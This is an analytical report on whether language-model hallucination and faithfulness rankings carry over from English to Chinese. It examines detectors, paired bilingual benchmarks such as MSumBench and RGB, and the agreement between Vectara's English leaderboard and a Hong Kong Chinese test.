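Language explains only part of LettuceDetect's weakness in Chinese. LettuceDetect and the detector in the row above it are both built on ModernBERT, which was trained mainly on English text, but the other detector was then trained on PsiloQA, which includes Chinese examples. That detector beats LettuceDetect by 21 points of overlap in Chinese, but also by 25 points in English, so LettuceDetect's main weakness here is that it was trained on a different kind of data. By average precision, the lead is 27 points in English and 36 in Chinese. The extra 9 points are a rough estimate of how much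 LettuceDetect loses by having no Chinese training examples.

Training on examples in other languages can also help. When Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT only on PsiloQA's Chinese examples, its overlap in Chinese was 10 points lower than when they trained it on all 14 languages. On Mu-SHROOM's human-labelled Chinese answers, adding the other languages raised overlap by 7 points but lowered average precision by 5, so their benefit is less certain on human labels.

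Another kind of detector uses the generator's internal state instead of its text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained such detectors on English questions and tested them in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The detectors transferred poorly, but adding examples in the target language to the training data narrowed the gap. When detectors were trained and tested in the same language, their accuracy often fell much less outside English than the accuracy of the models' answers did.

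*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found a similar loss between English and Arabic, using six models and 772 questions in both languages. The loss was smaller for models with broad multilingual training than for models built mainly for Arabic. Models gave systematically lower probabilities to Arabic words than to English ones, so a detector calibrated on English could flag ordinary Arabic as uncertain. The study corrected for this by rescaling each language separately.

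Neither study includes Chinese or gives the models a source document. Their results make it plausible that an internal-state detector would need Chinese examples too, but don't show how many. MSumBench reports only English results for English fact-checkers that read the text, such as MiniCheck and AlignScore, because of the tools' language limits. Some of them do very well in English. MiniCheck's correlation with human labels on medical summaries was 0.75, higher than GPT-4o's with either prompting method, but this is not evidence of how well it would work on Chinese.

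### Newer judges

The general-purpose judges in Bi'anBench and MSumBench all date from 2024. Current models are much more capable and probably score higher in Chinese, but there is little direct evidence. LongNovel's results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, combine Chinese with English.

LettuceDetect's 2026 model, built on Qwen3.5-2B, has an overlap score on PsiloQA of 72.4% in English and 65.0% in Chinese. Both are slightly better than mmBERT's scores, although the scoring may differ in detail. For the same predictions, the gap between the languages is 7 points by overlap but 19 points by span F1. One likely reason is that F1 pools all the characters in the test, which gives long answers more weight, while the overlap score is averaged over answers.

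Newer and larger judges can still fail on unfamiliar material. When LettuceDetect's developers tested two large general models, with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, on answers written by coding agents, the models flagged so many correct answers that their balanced accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. A judge that does well on Chinese encyclopedia questions could fail in the same way on Chinese contracts or customer records.

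A benchmark maker can measure this on a sample of the actual outputs. If people label some of them, the judge's recall r and false-alarm rate f follow directly, and the earlier formula can be turned round to estimate the true hallucination rate:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

With a measured hallucination rate of 22%, a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the estimated true rate is (22 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 15%. If the labelled sample has 200 outputs, 170 of them faithful, the false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 20%, even if the recall were known exactly. A sample of that size is enough to identify a bad judge, but separating generators that are only a few points apart takes thousands of labels, collected for each generator and in each language.

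## Does the order of models hold when one test is run in both languages?

On MSumBench, the strongest test available, six large models rank almost identically for faithfulness in English and Chinese, but all six make more errors in Chinese. In this test, the same models summarise the same documents in both languages.

The order of models can change for many reasons besides language. On CRUD-RAG, a Chinese news benchmark, the order by recall changed greatly just because the questions became harder. Running one test in both languages gives the best evidence because it keeps the task, difficulty and scoring rule as similar as possible.

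Researchers can build a bilingual test by translating the texts or by gathering texts in each language with the same procedure. The second method avoids translation errors, but the texts in one language may be harder than those in the other. MSumBench uses translation, while RGB, NoMIRACL and MIRAGE-Bench use texts written in each language.

### How MSumBench works

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* uses 150 English documents, 25 from each of six existing datasets, covering news, government reports, medical papers, booking conversations, meetings and interviews. GPT-4o translated the documents into Chinese sentence by sentence, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged translations that seemed wrong or unnatural. Bilingual native speakers corrected only the flagged sentences, so any errors Qwen missed remain in the Chinese text.

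Eight models summarised the English documents, and all but BART, which doesn't support Chinese, also summarised the Chinese ones. Each model wrote one summary per document at a setting that encourages varied wording, so a second run would give somewhat different scores.

Three crowdworkers then checked each sentence for factual errors, with help from a debate between three copies of Llama 3.1 70B:

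1. The Advocate argues that the sentence is faithful and cites the parts of the document that support it.
2. The Skeptic argues that it is unfaithful, cites conflicting parts and names a type of error.
3. The Adjudicator checks both arguments against the document and suggests a label.

The debate in MSumBench is meant to stop annotators from simply accepting a model's verdict. In UniSumEval, an earlier English benchmark, annotators had seen only one model's opinion. Two experts relabelled 624 sentences from each benchmark, and about 95% of the wrong labels they found in UniSumEval matched the model's suggestion. Measured against the experts' labels, the original labels had a balanced accuracy of 80.1% in UniSumEval and 92.8% in MSumBench.

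Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the models tested, so the debate could have favoured its summaries. If it did, the effect was small, because Llama came last of the six large models in both languages.

### The faithfulness scores

A summary's faithfulness score is the percentage of its sentences that contain no factual error. If one sentence in five is wrong, the score is 80. These are the average scores of the six large models, with d the English rank minus the Chinese rank:

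| Generator | English (rank) | Chinese (rank) | Change | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.42 (1) | 82.68 (1) | −6.74 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.95 (2) | 80.29 (2) | −7.66 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.02 (3) | 78.53 (4) | −8.49 | −1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.18 (4) | 80.26 (3) | −5.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.10 (5) | 78.42 (5) | −7.68 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.50 (6) | 77.10 (6) | −6.40 | 0 |

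Only Gemma and Gemini swap places. Six models make 15 pairs. Fourteen keep their order and one reverses, so Kendall's tau is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.94. Two random orders of six models would agree this closely less than 1% of the time.

The seventh model, mT5, comes last in both languages, and including it raises tau to 0.90. This adds little evidence that the order holds, because mT5 is an older and much weaker model, scoring 12.33 in English and 25.33 in Chinese. It is also the only one of the seven that scores higher in Chinese than in English.

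The scores themselves are 5.9 to 8.5 points lower in Chinese for the six large models, while only 5.9 points separate the best from the worst in English. Claude, the most faithful model in Chinese, scores lower there than Llama, the least faithful of the six, does in English. On average, the share of sentences with an error rises from 13% in English to 20% in Chinese. Estimates based on the English scores would therefore be too low for the Chinese error rates of all six models.

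### How secure is the order?

Several ranks depend on tiny differences. Gemini leads GPT-4o by 0.08 points in English. In Chinese, Qwen leads Gemini by 0.03 and Gemma leads GPT-4o by 0.11. If all three leads were reversed, tau would be 0.47 instead of 0.87.

Chance could easily have decided them. The scores of individual summaries might have a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is a plausible guess for summaries of a few sentences. The difference between two models over 150 documents would then have a margin of error of 4 or 5 points. In that case, Claude's lead over Llama is probably real in both languages, but the ranking of most models between them is uncertain.

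The order is much less stable for any one type of document. The table gives the average faithfulness of the six large models for each type and the tau between their English and Chinese orders, calculated from the published scores:

| Documents | English | Chinese | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 93.6 | 83.4 | 0.73 |
| Medical literature | 82.1 | 82.3 | 0.47 |
| Interviews | 88.9 | 82.6 | 0.20 |
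| Meetings | 76.6 | 64.9 | 0.07 |
| News | 91.0 | 86.2 | 0.00 |
| Government reports | 88.1 | 77.8 | −0.07 |

Llama goes from first place on English government reports to last on Chinese ones, and on news, Qwen drops from second place to last. Each of these scores is based on only 25 summaries, so much of the change in order is probably noise. But a company that needs summaries of Chinese government reports can't rely on the overall rank correlation (tau) of 0.87 to choose a model.

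Within English, the order also changes with the type of text. On the written documents (news, medical papers and reports), GPT-4o is last of the six models. On the conversations (bookings, meetings and interviews), it is first, just ahead of Claude. The other five keep the same order, but GPT-4o's move alone lowers tau between the two orders to 0.33. The order therefore changed more between written documents and conversations in English than it did between English and Chinese.

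The two orders agree partly because the English and Chinese versions share the same documents. If Claude happened to do better on these 150 documents than on others, that advantage would show up in both languages and make the orders agree. Tau would probably be lower if the Chinese test used new documents, which would be closer to the situation of someone who reads an English ranking and then runs the model on Chinese files.

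### What the summaries leave out

MSumBench also measures completeness, the percentage of a document's key facts that the summary includes. GPT-4o drew up the list of key facts for each document, and three models voted on which to keep. Here the losses in Chinese are much less even:

| Generator | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 | 53.6 | −1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.7 | 49.6 | −3.1 |
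| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.9 | 40.9 | −9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 41.2 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.2 | 24.8 | −14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.1 | 32.2 | −4.9 |

The three open-weight models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) lose an average of 9.7 points in completeness, and the three proprietary models lose 4.4. However, GPT-4o, which is proprietary, loses more than Gemma. The two groups differ much less in faithfulness, where the open-weight models lose 7.5 points and the proprietary models lose 6.8. Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.73.

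Completeness can matter more than the faithfulness ranking when two models are close. In Chinese, Qwen and Gemini are nearly tied on faithfulness, but Gemini's summaries contain 54% of the key facts and Qwen's contain 41%.

### Is faithfulness a property of the model?

The researchers conclude that faithfulness is "an inherent property of LLMs rather than a language-dependent factor". Their evidence is the mix of errors. They sorted unfaithful sentences into four types:

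- **Out-of-article:** the sentence adds something the document doesn't support.
- **Entity:** it gets a name, number or main subject wrong.
- **Relation:** it misstates how things are related, for instance through a wrong verb or preposition.
- **Sentence:** it contradicts the document so thoroughly that it needs major revision or removal.

The proportions were similar in English and Chinese, and for open-weight and proprietary models. This suggests that models make much the same kinds of errors in both languages, so a method that reduces errors in English may well help in Chinese too.

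But the proportions don't show how often errors occur, since they would stay the same if a model made twice as many errors of every type in Chinese. The faithfulness scores do measure how often errors occur, and they are lower in Chinese for all six large models. The paper's stability measure makes this drop look small. For example, Claude's faithfulness score falls from 89.4 to 82.7, which gives it a stability score of 94.75 out of 100 for faithfulness, although the share of its sentences with an error rises by more than half.

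The data better support a narrower claim. A model's faithfulness ranking seems to depend mostly on the model, but its error rate also depends on the language or on something else that changed with the language.

Translation errors are an obvious possible explanation for the lower Chinese scores. The crowdworkers read the Chinese summaries in English translation. If they checked these translations against the original English documents, a mistake in translating either the document or the summary could look like an error by the summariser. Such mistakes would lower all the models' Chinese scores together and leave their order mostly unchanged, which is roughly what happened.

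The results by document type don't show how much of the drop is real. Scores on medical papers don't drop, so writing in Chinese doesn't always make these models less faithful. Scores drop most on meetings, perhaps because informal speech is hard to translate, but they also fall by about 10 points on formal government reports. The paper's appendix mentions an increase in faithfulness for reports and interviews, but the large models' scores fall in both. Native speakers could measure the real drop by checking the Chinese summaries directly against the Chinese documents.

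### RGB: news in both languages

RGB avoids translation. For Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the aim was to test four abilities that a model needs when it answers from search results. They collected recent English and Chinese news, had ChatGPT write questions and answers about it, checked these by hand and searched the web for documents. Each question comes with five documents. RGB has 300 basic questions in each language, plus 100 for each of the last two abilities below:

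- **Noise robustness:** finding the answer when some of the documents are on the right subject but don't contain it.
- **Negative rejection:** declining to answer when none of the documents contains the answer.
- **Information integration:** answering a question that needs facts from several documents.
- **Counterfactual robustness:** noticing that the documents contain a factual error.

The six models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the scores in per cent, English first and Chinese second. The noise and integration figures are averages over the noise levels tested.

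| Generator | Noise robustness | Negative rejection | Information integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.2 → 87.9 | 45.0 → 43.3 | 46.7 → 56.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 87.7 → 85.5 | 35.7 → 25.3 | 47.3 → 59.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 85.8 → 85.1 | 25.0 → 17.0 | 38.7 → 55.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.9 → 72.9 | 33.3 → 24.7 | 52.0 → 34.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 79.7 → 74.4 | 41.3 → 36.3 | 29.0 → 39.7 |
| BELLE-7B | 75.9 → 82.4 | 32.3 → 13.7 | 32.7 → 42.7 |
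| **Kendall's tau** | **0.60** | **0.87** | **0.33** |
| **Spearman's rho** | **0.77** | **0.94** | **0.14** |

Of these tests, negative rejection comes closest to measuring hallucination, because a model that answers without evidence has to make something up or rely on memory. It is also the test where the order of models changed least between languages. All six models declined to answer less often in Chinese, so the order again carried over better than the scores.

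Vicuna alone causes the low correlation for information integration. It is built on Meta's mainly English Llama and ranks first in English and last in Chinese, while the other five models keep the same order. A model trained mostly on English can evidently change an otherwise stable ranking. The six large models in MSumBench all handle Chinese reasonably well, which may be one reason their order held.

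The negative rejection figures also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues told the models to decline with a fixed sentence and first counted only replies that contained it. By that count, ChatGPT declined 24.7% of the time in English and 5.3% in Chinese. When ChatGPT was used to judge whether a reply amounted to a refusal, the figures rose to 45.0% and 43.3%. The first count had missed most of the Chinese refusals because they were worded differently. Tau between the English and Chinese orders is about 0.2 under the first count and 0.87 under the second.

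The correlation between languages can't be calculated for counterfactual robustness because only ChatGPT qualified for the test in both. To qualify, a model had to answer at least 70% of the questions correctly from memory. When ChatGPT was given false documents, its accuracy fell from 89% to 9% in English and from 91% to 17% in Chinese. RGB counts the wrong answers as failures because the model should have spotted the errors in the documents, but a faithfulness test would count most of them as correct because they agree with the documents.

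Noise robustness and information integration don't measure faithfulness directly either. RGB counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected text, even if the rest of the answer is unsupported.

### NoMIRACL: is the answer there?

*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) presents NoMIRACL, an 18-language test of an ability similar to negative rejection. Native speakers wrote the questions and judged whether Wikipedia passages in their own language answered them. A model receives a question and up to ten passages, and must reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". It doesn't have to give the answer.

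The hallucination rate is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model says that an answer is present. The error rate is the share of answerable questions for which it says that it doesn't know. The results for two small models, based on up to 250 questions of each kind per language, show why both are needed. The last column is calculated from the two rates. All figures are in per cent:

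| Model and language | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, English | 19.2 | 41.6 | 69.6 |
| Mistral 7B, English | 42.8 | 8.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Chinese | 64.4 | 6.0 | 64.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Chinese | 45.2 | 13.2 | 70.8 |

The order holds when questions with and without a real answer count equally, with Mistral ahead of Llama by 5 points in English and 6 in Chinese. By hallucination rate alone, Llama is much better than Mistral in English and much worse in Chinese, a difference too large to be sampling error. But Llama's error rate falls from 41.6% in English to 6.0% in Chinese. Llama says "yes" far more readily in Chinese, so it catches more of the real answers but also produces more false ones.

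Rankings based on hallucination rate alone can mislead. A model can move up or down because it has become more or less willing to answer, even if its ability to tell whether the passages contain the answer has barely changed.

That willingness is easy to change. When Thakur and colleagues began the prompt by telling Mistral it was an evaluator, its hallucination rate rose to 62.4% in English and 62.8% in Chinese. When they asked for a step-by-step explanation, it fell to 34.8% and 31.6%. Changing the prompt therefore moved the rate by about 30 points, while the languages differed by at most 4 points for these three prompts. A fourth version, which repeated the instructions at the end, gave 50.8% and 58.4%. Fine-tuning Llama on NoMIRACL's training examples reversed its language gap, to 44.0% in English and 20.0% in Chinese.

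### MIRAGE-Bench: which answer is better?

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Thakur, Kazi and colleagues, 2024) reuses the same native-speaker questions but has models write full answers with citations. It tested 19 models in 18 languages, including English and Chinese. For each question, the models receive about ten Wikipedia passages, some relevant and some not. GPT-4o then compares the answers from every pair of models on 100 questions per language and picks the better answer each time.

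A Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into a ranking. It gives each model a strength s, chosen so that the probability of model A beating model B comes as close as possible to the observed results:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

In English, GPT-4o has a strength of 2.31 and Llama 3 70B has 1.08, so GPT-4o should win about 77% of their contests. GPT-4, at 2.24, is almost an even match for GPT-4o.

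Thakur and colleagues describe the rankings as usually stable across languages, with some exceptions. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B take the top four places in English, Japanese, Korean and at least eleven other languages. Lower places change more. Microsoft's Phi-3 small, for instance, is sixth in English but eighteenth in Arabic. The top places are therefore stable partly because the test included models of very different strength, so this stability is weaker evidence about closely matched models.

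The benchmark's best-known figure, an average tau of 0.909, measures how closely two rankings of models in the same language agree. One ranking is based on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the other on a cheaper program trained to predict those verdicts from measures such as citation quality and overlap with a reference answer. Neither the average nor the separate values for English (0.835) and Chinese (0.941) measure how closely the Chinese ranking agrees with the English one.

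MIRAGE-Bench also measures faithfulness only loosely, because GPT-4o judges the whole answer. One of the program's inputs measures whether the cited passages support each sentence. In tests on seven languages, though not English or Chinese, the program matched GPT-4o's ranking at least as well when that input and the one for output language were removed, so GPT-4o's judgments evidently depended more on other qualities. GPT-4o may also favour answers from OpenAI's models, which take the top two places in English.

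### Reports from multilingual news

Two newer benchmarks measure more directly whether the sources support what a system writes, but neither provides a Chinese ranking to compare with an English one. The first is RAGTIME, part of TREC, a long-running evaluation series organised by the US standards institute NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems write English reports from about a million news articles in each of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. A separate task uses only the English articles.

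No team entered both of RAGTIME's report-writing tasks, one English-only and one multilingual, so the results can't show whether the order of systems changes when sources in Chinese and other languages are added. The organisers plan to drop the English-only task in 2026. RAGTIME scores reports on sentence support, the share of sentences that every cited article fully supports, and nugget coverage, the share of expected facts that the report includes with a valid citation. The best system in the multilingual task had a sentence support of 64%.

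RAGTIME does help interpret the other correlations. Lawrie and colleagues scored the same short reports twice, once mainly with human assessors and once with Llama 3 70B as the judge. Tau between the two orders was 0.66 for sentence support. An English–Chinese tau of about 0.6 from an automatic judge could therefore fall short of 1 entirely because of the judge's mistakes. MSumBench's human labels make its result more convincing than one based on a judge alone.

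### Native questions with human labels

The second benchmark, MEMERAG, has human faithfulness labels on answers to native speakers' questions in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi, but not Chinese. Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) argue in *MEMERAG* that translated benchmarks should be used alongside native ones, because translated text tends to have simpler grammar and vocabulary and may not reflect what users in each language prefer.

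Their results give a reason to doubt that models are always most faithful in English. Annotators found that the passages supported 65% of the English sentences, compared with 71% in German and 74% in Hindi. However, the questions and annotators differ between languages. Annotators labeled 10% of the English sentences as faulty reasoning, but fewer than 2% in each of the other languages. That gap may reflect how they applied the label as much as what the models wrote.

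To test the order of models in Chinese, MEMERAG would also need every model to answer the same questions. It has 250 questions per language, but each of its five models answered a different 50, so a model could do well because its questions were easier. Cruz Blandón and colleagues chose this design to get a varied set of answers for testing judges. Having every model answer all 250 questions in each language would mean labelling five times as many answers.

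## Does an English leaderboard predict a Chinese one?

MSumBench's ranking of models held in Chinese, but most people choosing a model for Chinese documents have no paired test. They are more likely to look at a well-known English leaderboard, which seems to be a poor guide. Thirteen models appear both on the English leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, and in a Chinese test from the University of Hong Kong. The two rankings of these models are almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.08. Language may explain little of this mismatch, because two English leaderboards also rank models quite differently.

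### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara gives each model an article and tells it to write a summary using only the information in it. A detector called HHEM then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count against a model, but the leaderboard lists each model's answer rate separately.

Until late 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had models summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. At least one model refused 169 of them because of content filters, so the leaderboard compared models on the other 831. By August 2025, over 90 models had hallucination rates below 5%, and some rankings looked odd. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had a rate of 3.7%, while Claude 4 Opus had 4.8%. Claude's summaries averaged 110 words and Qwen's 65, so Claude had more room for error.

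Vectara replaced the documents because the best models' scores had become too close together. The new set has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult texts, such as a technical manual on how a device starts up. The new prompt also limits a summary to 20% of the article's length.

Rates were much higher on the new articles. At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. The ranking also changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a slightly lower rate than Flash-Lite on the old articles (2.4% against 2.9%), but its rate on the new ones was over 10%. Both tests are in English and use a version of HHEM, so new articles and a new prompt can evidently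 change the ranking even when the language stays the same.

Vectara gives no accuracy figure for HHEM on Chinese text in its accounts of either test. It also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells HHEM and because its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, was fifth on the August board.

### Do the detectors agree with people?

FaithBench's results suggest that hallucination detectors often disagree with human labels. The best detector tested on its English summaries had a balanced accuracy of 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. FaithBench contains only challenging cases, so detectors should do better on ordinary summaries.

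Even so, models with such low rates could easily change rank if HHEM raises more false alarms for some than for others. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus are 3.3 points apart on the August leaderboard. HHEM could produce that gap by wrongly flagging about three more of every 100 faithful summaries from Claude than from GPT-4o.

Vectara's researchers responded with FaithJudge, a language-model judge. Its prompt includes hallucinations that people have marked in other models' answers based on the same source, so it has examples of some of the mistakes that the source tends to provoke. *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* covers summarisation, question answering and data-to-text. For a Chinese version, people would first need to mark errors in Chinese answers.

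FaithJudge produces much higher hallucination rates than HHEM. All 12 models in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) also appear on Vectara's August board, though a few versions may differ. GPT-4o's rate is 15.85% with FaithJudge and 1.5% on the August board. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.26. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for much of the disagreement, since it ranks third on one board and last on the other, but tau is still only 0.44 without it.

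These two tests are both in English and come from the same company, so a tau of 0.26 between an English and a Chinese leaderboard would not be enough to show that language caused the disagreement.

### The Hong Kong test

*Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, September 2025) reports results for 37 Chinese and American models tested in Chinese. Each model's final score is the average of a factual score and a "faithful" score.

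The factual questions come without a source document. One asks which day of the week the 2020 Spring Festival fell on (Saturday). Others contain a false premise. In one, someone says they disliked the iPhone they had in 2000 and asks for a better phone, but the first iPhone went on sale in 2007. Another asks for the line before 独在异乡为异客 ("Alone, a stranger in a foreign land"), but the poem begins with that line.

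The faithful half has two kinds of question. HKU Business School calls them instruction consistency and contextual consistency:

- **Instruction consistency** means obeying a rule about the content or format of the answer. One question asks for a short essay in which the character 树 (tree) appears exactly three times, and another for a description of the sky that doesn't use the word 天空 (sky).
- **Contextual consistency** means staying within a supplied text. In one example, the model reads a passage about ancient gold and silverware and has to decide whether a statement about it is correct. According to the statement, archaeological finds are fewer than the objects in written records but more valuable. The passage never compares their value, so a model that accepts the statement is wrong.

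Only the second kind tests faithfulness in the usual sense. An essay with too many trees breaks an instruction, but it doesn't misreport a source. The gold and silver question depends on a source, but the model has to check someone else's statement, which is closer to a judge's task than to writing a faithful summary.

HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gives both scores for every model. These six show how far they can diverge:

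| Model | Overall rank | Factual | Faithful | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 1 | 72 | 100 | 86 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 71 | 80 | 76 |
| o3 | 6 | 49 | 100 | 75 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 7 | 57 | 88 | 73 |
| Yi-Lightning | 27 | 28 | 80 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 33 | 56 | 45 |

Grok 4 ranks 22 places above Yi-Lightning overall, although their faithful scores are the same. Someone who wants a model to answer from supplied documents should compare faithful scores and ignore the final score. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro has the highest faithful score of the Chinese models, at 88.

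The faithful scores are also much less precise than they look. Answers are marked right or wrong, and all 37 scores are multiples of 4, so this half of the test probably has only 25 questions. The difference between 80 and 84 would then be one question, and the 20 points between GPT-4o and o3 would be five. If two equally good models had different results on exactly five questions, all five would favour the same model about one time in 16.

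The standings have no later edition. As of August 2026, the HKU Business School AI Evaluation Lab listed only one hallucination study among its research.

### Matching the models

The August 2025 version of Vectara's board is the best one to compare with the Hong Kong results, because it is from almost the same date and lists the exact rate for each model. Seven models have the same name and apparently the same setting on both. GPT-5 makes eight if Hong Kong's "Thinking" mode corresponds to Vectara's "high" reasoning setting. Five more match only approximately, because Vectara tested a preview or because a name covers more than one version:

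| Model | Vectara: hallucination rate, % | Hong Kong: faithful score | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 84 | Vectara used a preview |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 100 | "High" against "Thinking" |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 80 | Same name |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0 | 80 | Same name |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 | 84 | Vectara used a beta version |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6 | 84 | Vectara used a preview |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0 | 56 | Same name |
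| o4-mini | 4.6 | 96 | Same name |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.8 | 96 | Same name |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 80 | Same name |
| o3 | 6.8 | 100 | Same name |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.7 | 68 | Later version; the first has 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.0 | 80 | Later version; the first has 3.9% |

The English and Chinese rankings don't agree perfectly. A low hallucination rate is good on Vectara's board and a high faithful score is good in the Hong Kong evaluation, so if the rankings matched, the faithful scores would fall steadily down the table. But o3, which has the third-highest hallucination rate in English, has a perfect faithful score in Chinese.

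The many ties call for a version of Kendall's tau known as tau-b. With C and D counted as in ordinary tau, N the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ the numbers of pairs tied on each board,

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

The 13 models form 78 pairs. Of these, 36 are in the same order on both leaderboards, 30 are in the opposite order, one is tied on Vectara's leaderboard and 11 are tied on the Hong Kong one. Kendall's τ_b is therefore (36 − 30)/√(77 × 67) = 0.08. Spearman's rho, with tied models sharing a rank, is 0.17. Using the other listed versions of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps τ_b between 0.06 and 0.14.

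With only the eight closest matches, tau is −0.16 and rho is −0.18, but eight models are too few to show that the order is reversed. Without GPT-5, whose settings may not quite match, tau drops to −0.54.

The result for all 13 models also depends heavily on two of them. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini do well on the Hong Kong board and poorly on Vectara's, and leaving them out raises tau from 0.08 to 0.30. Their effect on the result is the only reason to exclude them, but the change is so large that we can't tell whether the real agreement is absent or moderate. Strong agreement is unlikely with or without them.

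The comparison provides almost no evidence about Chinese models. Of the 23 in the Hong Kong test, only the two from DeepSeek have a usable match. Doubao and Baidu's ERNIE aren't on Vectara's August board. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Moonshot's Kimi are, but the Hong Kong results don't give the size of the Qwen model or the version of Kimi. This English board therefore can't help a buyer choose between Doubao and ERNIE, even if it predicts the order of American models well.

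### Why might the two orders differ?

Several things change between the two tests at once:

| | Vectara, August 2025 | Hong Kong, faithful half |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Chinese |
| Task | Summarise a document | Follow writing rules and answer questions about a text |
| Scoring | HHEM detector | Right or wrong, question by question |
| Source texts | Short documents, mostly news | Passages of unstated length, or none |
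| Size | 831 documents | Probably 25 questions |

The task may be the most important difference. GPT-4o missed about five questions on HKU Business School's test, and all of them could have been about following instructions, such as the number of trees in an essay. If so, it was as faithful to the supplied texts as o3. Models that reason before answering can count characters and correct a draft, which might explain why o3 and o4-mini do so well. Separate scores for following instructions and for faithfulness would test this, but the school has published only the combined score.

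The choice of judge could matter as much. For example, HHEM might wrongly mark claims as unsupported more often because of how o3 writes, or o3 might really add more unsupported detail when it summarises. Human labels on a sample of o3's and GPT-4o's summaries would distinguish these explanations.

Reasoning mode is easier to examine, because both boards list some models with different settings. HKU Business School concludes that reasoning models hallucinate less, but its faithful scores don't support that. Four models have entries with and without a thinking mode under the same name:

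| Model | Faithful, without thinking | Faithful, with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 96 | 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 88 | 84 |
| Qwen 3 | 76 | 76 |
| Grok 3 | 84 | 76 |

None improves, although the largest drop is probably only two questions. The English results are mixed: GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.4% at the "high" setting and 4.9% at "minimal", while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two modes differed by only 0.1 points. More reasoning has no consistent effect in either language, so a mismatch in settings could move a model up or down the ranking. This could affect the Gemini entries, because Vectara doesn't give a reasoning setting for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a later study, HKU Business School classed Pro as a reasoning model and Flash as a general one.

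The model version can also make a large difference. Vectara's hallucination rate for DeepSeek-V3 rose from 3.9% in the first version to 8.0% in the March 2025 version, while the rate for DeepSeek-R1 fell by almost half between versions. Across 13 models these changes largely cancel out, but they could mislead someone comparing the two DeepSeek models, because V3 has a much lower rate than R1 in the first versions and nearly the same rate in the later ones.

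Text length probably also affects how models rank. Vectara found that hallucination rates generally rose with article length, and a model that handles short news well may struggle with a long manual. The effect on this comparison is impossible to estimate without knowing how long the Hong Kong passages are.

The language, task and judge all change together for every model, so the comparison can't show which of them caused a drop in rank. HHEM's leaderboard and FaithJudge's are both in English but have low agreement, which shows that a different task and judge can produce much of the disagreement without a change of language. MSumBench, which keeps the task and judge the same, found that the models' order changed little between languages.

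A more informative test would change only the language. Researchers could give the same versions of the same 13 models Vectara's summarisation prompt in Chinese, with Chinese articles of similar length and difficulty. People would need to label a sample of each model's summaries to check the detector. SuperCLUE-Faith, another Chinese faithfulness benchmark, could provide a second comparison if researchers can match its model versions and settings.

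Running the Hong Kong questions in English would be cheaper, but only the questions about a supplied text would translate well. The report's Chinese edition, *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, includes an essay that fails the tree question because it contains 树 ("tree") six times. In the English edition's translation, "trees" appears exactly three times, so the answer labelled as a hallucination follows the instruction.
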